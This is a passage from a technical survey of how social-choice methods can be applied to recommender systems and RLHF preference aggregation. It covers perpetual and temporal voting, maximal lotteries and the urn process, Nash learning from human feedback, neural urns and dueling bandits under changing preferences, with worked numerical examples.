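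The rotating dictator is fully strategyproof, since a voter's ballot counts only when that voter decides alone. Borodin and Lueger prove that it comes arbitrarily close to the proportional version of justified representation as the number of rounds grows relative to the number of voters. A committee of ten completes a cycle in ten rounds, while a platform with a million users would need a million. In a short series, the rotating dictator can leave half the voters with nothing.

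### Ranked ballots

Approval ballots show which options a voter finds acceptable, but RLHF annotators usually rank answers or compare pairs. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) treats each voter's top few options as approved and requires proportionality wherever the cutoff falls.

With rankings, no rule can always satisfy the extended version. Suppose one voter always ranks a over b over c, and another always ranks c over b over a. If only first choices count as approved, each voter is entitled to half the rounds, so a and c must both win at some point. If the top two choices count as approved, both voters approve of b in every round, so there must be one voter who approves of every winner. These requirements conflict because neither voter approves of both a and c.

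If the same cutoff applies to everyone in every round, a rule can achieve the proportional version, but only by using all the ballots in advance. For groups that agree in every round, the rule needs only the number of rounds in advance, even if the cutoff changes between rounds. If each voter may have a different cutoff in each round, even the basic version can be impossible. In that case, the rotating dictator falls short of the proportional version by a limited number of rounds, and Hazon and colleagues prove that no rule has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

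### When decisions change preferences

Perpetual voting lets preferences change but treats the changes as given. Earlier research on dynamic social choice also models what causes them. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) models the process as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose effects unfold over time. Each state is a profile of everyone's preferences, and each decision affects the probability of moving to other states. A policy that assigns a decision to every state is a voting rule, and designers can require it to satisfy axioms while maximising long-term reward.

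This model can represent the feedback loops in feeds and chatbots, but its results depend on what counts as reward. Suppose one pizza supporter converts to sushi each time the group eats it. Ten days of pizza satisfy 30 individual wishes, and ten days of sushi satisfy 2 + 3 + 4 + 7 × 5 = 44. A policy that maximises total satisfaction would serve sushi from the first day, against the majority's wishes, because eating sushi changes what people want. The 1/(1 + s) rule does not reward changing people's tastes, but it also does not account for the possibility that its decisions may be changing them.

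A 2017 proposal by Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer is closer to perpetual voting. As Lackner describes it, people report how much each option is worth to them, and the method aims for high Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's accumulated benefits. This favours balance because the product is zero if anyone gets nothing. Suppose three diners want pizza, two want sushi, and each meal a diner wants is worth 1. Three pizzas and two sushis then give 3³ × 2² = 108, four pizzas and one sushi give 64, and five pizzas give 0. The method requires numerical benefits, which clicks and comparisons don't supply directly.

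### What recommenders and RLHF would need

All the perpetual rules depend on who has won before, so voters need lasting identities. Lackner leaves open how to treat newcomers and people who miss rounds. Under the 1/(1 + s) rule, a new account has as much weight as 100 users with 99 wins each combined, so anyone could regain full weight by registering again. Under Perpetual Consensus, a voter who stays away for ten rounds returns with ten extra units of weight.

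*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 voters over 50 rounds. Absences made dry spells longer under the perpetual rules and, under Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, made influence much less equal. A model trained on each voter's past approvals then voted whenever that voter was absent. With these models, the length of dry spells and the equality of influence stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, when the models had too little to learn from. The simulated voters had stable tastes over known features, which made them easier to predict than real users.

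The rounds must also be comparable in importance, because a win on the use of bullet points would reduce an annotator's future influence as much as a win on abortion. Independence of uncontroversial decisions matters too, because many prompts have an answer that everyone accepts. Under a rule that violates it, thousands of questions about capital cities could delay the minority's first win on a contested subject, just as the lunches delayed the first win for sushi.

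RLHF data often lack a usable record of how well past decisions have satisfied each annotator. If a different annotator labels each prompt alone, every label matches its annotator's preference and the labels are proportional by construction, but the reward model then pools them. If 60 per cent of the labels on a recurring question favour one answer and 40 per cent the other, a moderately optimised policy may give the two answers in those proportions, but a strongly optimised one gives the majority's answer almost every time. To find out whose preferences are losing out, developers would have to compare the policy's answers with each annotator's preferences, which requires keeping labels linked to annotators.

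A reward model is also a fixed rule, so it can't make up for a group's past losses while the chatbot is in use. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether one fixed set of feature weights can still be proportional. Their standard is that a group with a share α of the population should agree with at least a share α of the pairwise rankings over time. Suppose 60 per cent of people want longer answers ranked first and 40 per cent want shorter ones. Averaging their weights ranks longer answers first every time, so the minority agrees with none of the rankings.

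Baharav and colleagues instead choose the direction in feature space with the smallest average squared angle to people's own directions. They prove that this angular mean meets the standard if the items are spread evenly in all directions. In the example, the chosen direction is 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 60 per cent of the rankings and the minority with 40 per cent. But if the only other feature is the number of headings, which neither group cares about, the rule gives headings about three times as much weight as length. This is a poor compromise, since agreement is proportional because the ranking depends mostly on a feature irrelevant to the dispute.

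In three real preference datasets, people agreed enough that every method met the standard. When the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, the angular mean was much more proportional than the ordinary average. A rule that could adjust to each batch of items did even better.

Chandak and colleagues tested perpetual rules on preferences about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They trained a separate model on each country's responses, had the models vote on new dilemmas, and compared the results with those of a single model trained on everyone's responses. When the countries' preferences differed enough, the proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more equally. This is evidence for keeping groups' preferences separate until a decision is made, although the voters were models of countries rather than people.

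The link to live platforms and chatbots is more speculative in these papers. Teh mentions choosing a featured creator each day as a motivation, and the comparison suits a shared slot like this better than a personal feed, where users can see different items. Hazon and colleagues open with imaginary annotators, half of whom prefer concise answers, a third detailed ones and a sixth cautious ones. Over six prompts, a proportional rule would select three concise answers, two detailed ones and one cautious one as training targets. A model trained on that mixture might learn to vary its style at random, which would serve users less well than learning which style each of them wants.

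## The urn process and maximal lotteries: sampling a collective choice from single comparisons

Perpetual voting rules need a record of how often each voter has won, but the procedure that Brandl and Brandt (2021) propose in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* stores only an urn of labelled balls. People compare two options at a time, and over many rounds the contents of the urn come close to a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other option or lottery beats by majority in expectation. Halpern and colleagues credit maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras, who described them in the 1960s, and to Peter Fishburn, who developed them in 1984.

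### A game on majority margins

The margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, so a majority of 55 to 45 per cent is a margin of 0.1. In a game based on these margins, two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, and each player's payoff is the margin of their option over the other player's. If majorities form a cycle, a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices, as in rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that a player who chooses using these probabilities never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. This is an equilibrium strategy of the game.

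Suppose A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.3. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. The table shows how each option does against this lottery.

| Option | When the lottery picks A | When it picks B | When it picks C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 | −0.3 × 1/6 = −0.05 | 0 |
| B | −0.1 × 1/3 = −0.033 | 0 | +0.2 × 1/6 = 0.033 | 0 |
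| C | +0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 | −0.2 × 1/2 = −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each option's expected margin against the lottery is zero, so no option beats it. No mixture of options can beat it either, since a mixture's margin is an average of these zeros. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. C has the lowest probability even though its win over A is the largest in the cycle. It gains so much against A that the lottery must select B, which beats C, often enough to offset that gain. The Borda count would tie B and C.

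If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is to name it every time, so the lottery picks it with certainty. In the five-person colour example, the lottery always picks blue.

### The urn, round by round

Brandl and Brandt's process works as follows:

1. Fill an urn with N balls, each labelled with one option. Any starting mixture will do.
2. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer. If the labels match, there is nothing to ask.
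3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back. The winner is the collective choice for that round.
4. With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, the round instead relabels one randomly drawn ball with a randomly chosen option.

Let p(A) be the share of balls labelled A, m(A) the average margin of A over a randomly drawn ball, and d the number of options. In one round, the number of A balls changes on average by

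2(1 − r) × p(A) × m(A) + r × (1/d − p(A))

The first term increases the number of balls for options that beat the current mixture. The second pulls every option towards an equal share, which brings back options that have disappeared.

In the colour example, red has the advantage at first if the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. Its average margin is 0.27, compared with 0.13 for blue and −0.4 for green. But green balls soon become rare, so red gets fewer easy wins and blue overtakes it. If voters never relabelled the balls, green would stay at a third of the urn and red would win most often, in 42 per cent of rounds. Brandl and Brandt note that a fixed urn picks options in proportion to their Borda scores. Relabelling therefore changes the voting rule, because it changes what each option has to compete against.

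When majorities form a cycle, the labels' shares tend to rise and fall in turn. In the example with A, B and C, starting from an equal mixture, B and C grow while A shrinks. Once A is rare, C has few A balls left to beat, so B takes over, and A then recovers. Mutation prevents these swings from continuing undiminished, as they would in an urn with unlimited balls, and prevents a finite urn from eventually ending up with the same label on every ball.

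### What converges, and how quickly

Brandl and Brandt prove that the urn's composition is close to a maximal lottery in nearly all rounds. A designer can choose how close it must be and what share of rounds may be exceptions. A low enough mutation rate, with an urn large enough for that rate, then meets both limits in the long run with probability 1. The frequencies of the collective choices over many rounds also approach the lottery. The urn's composition never settles, because new votes and mutations keep changing it.

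A high mutation rate moves the urn's shares away from the maximal lottery. With a very large urn, a rate of 1 per cent in the cycle above leads to shares of about 32, 51 and 17 per cent for A, B and C, close to the lottery. A rate of 20 per cent leads to 25, 46 and 29 per cent. But if the rate is too low for the size of the urn, one option takes over by chance and stays dominant for a long time before another replaces it.

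Brandl and Brandt's simulations used much larger urns when majorities formed a cycle:

| Preferences | Balls | Mutation rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner with two-thirds majorities | 50 | 2% | 1,000 |
| A cycle of three options | 5,000 | 4% | 500,000 |
| Four options, three of them in a cycle | 50,000 | 1% | 10 million |

In the first simulation, the Condorcet winner held at least 90 per cent of the balls from round 177 onwards, with three exceptions. By then, 160 of the 900 voters had made a comparison. The process depends only on the margins, so the same run could have occurred with nine million voters. The cycles are harder because the urn has to keep the options in particular proportions instead of filling up with one of them.

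The probability of falling short of the target shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the theorem doesn't give the rate, so a site can't use it to work out how many rounds it needs. Until it has run for enough rounds, the process may often choose poor options, including ones that everybody ranks below the same alternative.

### Using the urn on a stream

The urn process suits streaming data because people can join, leave or change their minds without any totals needing correction. Each voter only has to compare two options at a time, which is easier than ranking the whole list. The process also limits the information collected about each person, since it stores neither names nor ballots.

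The theorem assumes fixed preferences but holds for any starting mixture, so if preferences change and then stay put, the urn moves towards the new lottery. In the earlier case, where a 60 per cent majority switches from blue to red, the formula above implies that an urn of 1,000 balls with a mutation rate of 2 per cent takes about 7,700 rounds before half its balls are red. Only about 2,100 of those rounds need a voter, because the others mostly draw two balls of the same colour. Unlike with equally weighted ballots, the delay doesn't depend on how many people voted before the change. An urn of 10,000 balls would fluctuate less but take ten times as long, which is much the same trade-off as in choosing the length of a sliding window. If opinion keeps moving faster than the urn can follow, the theorem gives no guarantee.

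Like exponential decay, the urn violates anonymity, because recent voters influence the current mixture more than earlier ones. The proof also requires a random voter in each round, but a website can only ask whoever is visiting. If heavy users answer most of the questions, the urn will approximate the maximal lottery of those users.

A large and changing catalogue causes further difficulty. With a million posts and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, a given post enters the urn by mutation once in 100 million rounds on average, and it starts with a single ball. Even if 60 per cent of people prefer it to everything already in the urn, it would vanish two times out of three, because early defeats can eliminate it before it spreads. Brandl and Brandt note that their results still hold if some mutations are more likely than others, so a site could introduce new posts more often.

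### The principles it satisfies

Maximal lotteries satisfy several principles that no single-winner rule can satisfy together. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, by Brandl and colleagues, shows that they are the only lotteries that are consistent both when electorates are merged and when similar options are grouped.

Consistency for merged electorates applies only when two groups choose the same lottery. In the earlier nine-voter example, a Condorcet rule elected red on both days but green overall. The maximal lottery instead gives each colour a probability of one third on Monday and picks red with certainty on Tuesday. These lotteries differ, so green can win the combined vote without violating the principle, even if red happens to be drawn on both days.

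Consistency for similar options means that adding copies of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Adding paraphrases of red eventually made blue win under the Borda count, but the maximal lottery selects blue with or without them. Brandl and Brandt add that removing an option with no chance of winning has no effect, and that no group of voters gains by abstaining.

Adding an exact copy of an answer is harmless, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however similar the two answers are. Suppose 50.5 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the lottery always picks A. Someone then adds a paraphrase of A that beats A by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent and loses to B by the same margin. The three answers form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to a third. The increase would be the same if the margins were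 a thousand times smaller. Maximal lotteries are therefore fragile on questions where opinion is almost evenly divided.

The urn satisfies the principles only approximately. A Condorcet winner gets nearly all the balls, but mutation keeps adding balls for other alternatives. Brandl and Brandt prove that a close enough approximation to the lottery nearly satisfies consistency across electorates, provided the lottery is unique, as it almost always is.

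Voters who care only about the current round have no reason to lie, since they are choosing between two options, but a voter who looks further ahead might. In the cycle above, suppose a voter likes C best and prefers B to A. They could still pick A over B, because C beats A but loses to B.

### When a random choice is acceptable

Brandl and colleagues think lotteries suit small, frequent decisions, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. They accept that many people would see choosing the US president by lottery as a failure of democracy. Maximal lotteries also involve little randomness. With up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning under several assumptions about preferences.

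Because a maximal lottery uses chance so sparingly, it doesn't protect permanent minorities. With a fixed split of 51 to 49, it picks the majority's option every time, as majority voting does. Random dictatorship, the strategyproof rule that follows a randomly chosen person, would give the minority 49 per cent of the decisions. But it never picks an option that everyone ranks second, even as a compromise when people are bitterly divided over their first choices.

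Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model before fine-tuning resembles a random dictatorship, with people weighted by how much text they wrote. Training it towards a maximal lottery would make it give the majority's choice wherever there is one, instead of roughly reflecting the range of opinion. This is an improvement if one answer is simply better, but it is harder to defend for questions of taste.

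### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the same game to language models in 2023, calling their method Nash learning from human feedback. Each player is a policy instead of an option. The aim is to find the policy whose answers do best in comparisons against its strongest possible opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will choose, but the model doesn't have to give each answer a single score, so its predictions can contain a majority cycle.

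In practice, a policy competes against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one such method, Self-Play Preference Optimization. In each round, the policy produces several answers to a prompt. Each answer's reward is its average predicted win rate against the others, and reinforcement learning makes higher-reward answers more likely. After the last round, the method returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, which averages out any cycling between rounds.

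This reward is a Borda score with the current policy as the comparison distribution. The section on reward models showed that red leads while green is common and blue leads once green is rare. Standard RLHF fixes the scores after collecting comparisons, so red's score can still include its wins over green after the policy has stopped producing green. Self-play recalculates the scores as the policy changes. Training can settle only at a maximal lottery, which is a policy where every answer it still gives wins half of its comparisons against the policy's own answers, and no other answer wins more than half.

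Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the two coincide, provided that when someone is indifferent, each answer gets half a win. Developers usually record only which answer people selected, but this gives the same result if indifferent people choose at random. Since some people may tend to pick whichever answer comes first, developers need to randomise the order.

Deployed versions usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as RLHF does. According to Halpern and colleagues, the penalised game still has a single equilibrium, but it is a compromise between the maximal lottery and the original model's behaviour.

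### Three colours and a small language model

To test these properties, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. For each of three imaginary populations, they generated 2,048 comparisons, then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with self-play.

| Population | Model trained with RLHF | Model trained with self-play |
|---|---|---|
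| Five-person example, red and blue only | Blue | Blue |
| Five-person example with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three-person cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first two rows, each model gave the listed colour almost every time. Adding green, which nobody ranked first, reversed RLHF's answer but not self-play's. In the cycle, RLHF settled on green even though the three colours had equal support.

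The experiment shows that the theory works when its assumptions hold. The self-play model didn't have to learn to predict preferences, because the researchers looked up each win rate in the data. They also made 10 per cent of every training batch an even mixture of the three colours, which stopped any colour from disappearing, much as mutation does in the urn. Both steps are hard to apply to essays or code, where almost every answer is new. The RLHF copy had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so it went to extremes that developers usually try to limit.

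Another objection is that there are so many possible long answers that no single one is likely to beat all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that it is enough to choose from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. This set always exists. For a summary of the French Revolution, it might be a collection of good summaries, and a chatbot could reasonably give any of them. The reply is convincing if the set is small, but if cycles are as common as the annotator models suggest, the set could include answers of very different quality.

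Researchers have applied Nash learning to problems far larger than choosing among three colours. Halpern and colleagues list several recent training methods that use the same kind of self-play, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention earlier comparisons with RLHF. Such comparisons typically measure how often people or a preference model favour the resulting answers. A high win rate is useful, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot gives each answer with the probability the lottery assigns it, or that its answers are robust to irrelevant alternatives.

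### A neural urn for each kind of user

One urn gives everyone the same lottery, while a recommender or chatbot often knows something about the user. Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, replaces the urn with a small neural network. The network takes a description of the user and outputs a number of balls for each option. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Pick a user at random and let the network calculate the contents of that user's urn.
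2. Draw two options in proportion to their numbers of balls, and ask the user which one they prefer.
3. Calculate what the urn would contain with one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser.
4. Adjust the network slightly so that its output moves towards that new content.
5. Occasionally make a similar adjustment with a randomly chosen option as the winner, to keep every option available.

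If users are described only by their group, the method works almost as if each group had its own urn. With richer descriptions, one user's vote also changes the urns of similar users.

Heymann assumes that every user has definite preferences, and that choices look random only because the system cannot tell some users apart. In the colour example, a system with no information about the five people would record a 3–2 split between blue and red. If it could identify the red supporters, it would show them red and everyone else blue. A lottery is necessary only when users the system cannot tell apart disagree.

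Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a popular method for recommenders, treats an item that a user clicked as preferred to one they didn't, and gives each user-item pair a score. Among users with the same description, these scores can't represent cyclic preferences.

Heymann tested the method on simulated users and options placed at random on a plane, where each user preferred the nearer of two options. The network received as input only the grid square a user was in. When preferences within a square formed a cycle, the contents of the neural urn kept oscillating. Heymann therefore trained a second network to predict the urn's average contents over time, a step called distillation.

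In five tests, the distilled network won half of its comparisons against maximal lotteries that Heymann calculated directly for each square. No policy with the same information can win more than half against them. Against the Borda winner, the network won between 62 and 78 per cent. Measuring win rates favours the lottery, which is designed to win head-to-head comparisons. Heymann doesn't specify whether the Borda winner was the same for every square. If it was, part of the network's advantage came from adapting to the user.

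*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) repeats the exercise with two groups of imaginary users. In one group, a scoring method would fail to choose the option the majority prefers, just as RLHF fails with the colours. The neural urn recovered the correct lotteries for both groups. These tests used short, fixed lists of options and honest answers to direct questions. Heymann leaves testing at scale to future work and notes that companies usually judge recommenders by short-term engagement, which a maximal lottery may not increase.

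### Choosing the next pair while preferences change

Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called dueling bandits. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the classic problem is to find the best of several machines while losing as little as possible on the others. In the dueling version, the learner shows two options and finds out only which one wins. A good method has to try options it knows little about while showing as few poor ones as possible. Chatbot Arena can favour informative comparisons because its visitors come to judge chatbots, but a music service that keeps playing bad songs will lose listeners.

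The urn is a simple strategy of this kind. It shows options in proportion to their current shares, so unpopular ones appear rarely. It also keeps trying random options at a constant rate, however much evidence has accumulated. This lets it detect when a once unpopular option becomes popular, but it is wasteful if preferences are stable, since a method that remembers past results can then experiment less and less. Researchers on dueling bandits also arrived at the maximal lottery independently, as a target for cases with no Condorcet winner, and called it the von Neumann winner.

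Most research on dueling bandits assumes that preferences stay the same. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In the paper's model, a system repeatedly proposes options and sees how people rank them. The system's regret is the total benefit it loses compared with always choosing the single option that turns out best overall. It learns successfully if its average regret per round falls towards zero.

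They prove that no method can guarantee this if preferences may change arbitrarily from one round to the next, even with only two options. Suppose, for example, that half the visitors gain 1 unit from A rather than B, and the other half gain 0.1 from B rather than A. In a second population, the roles of A and B are reversed. The system records an even split in both cases. Always choosing A is best in the first population, by an average of 0.45 units per visitor, and always choosing B is best in the second by the same amount. Whatever the system does, it loses at least 0.225 units per visitor in one of the two populations, and having more visitors doesn't reduce this loss.

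Learning is possible if the total change in preferences grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues estimate current preferences from a sliding window of recent rankings. If the total change stays below a fixed limit and people rank every option each round, the upper bound on average regret falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If people rank only a few proposed options, the same reduction takes about 100,000 times as many.

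People's rankings must also be somewhat noisy. If the better option always came first, a ranking would contain no information about how much better it was.

These guarantees are better suited to one user whose tastes drift slowly than to a crowd of different users. When a new person arrives in every round, preferences can change completely each time, and the total change then grows as fast as the number of rounds. The urn process avoids the impossibility only because it has a different goal. It is designed to find what majorities prefer, so it treats an even split as a tie and doesn't measure which side cares more.

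Liu and colleagues also simulated a service that chooses between four language models for a single user. The prompts came from a public dataset, and a reward model ranked the answers in place of the user. Average regret fell over time. In other simulations with ten options and ten million rounds, their method kept working when preferences changed faster than the proof allows.

The largest of these tests ran for millions of rounds, but none collected votes from people while the process was running. Brandl and Brandt simulated their voters, Maura-Rivero and colleagues invented theirs, as did Heymann, and Liu and colleagues used a reward model. The tests therefore don't show whether real users would answer enough comparisons to keep an urn up to date, or whether they would accept a system that sometimes gives two people different answers to the same question.
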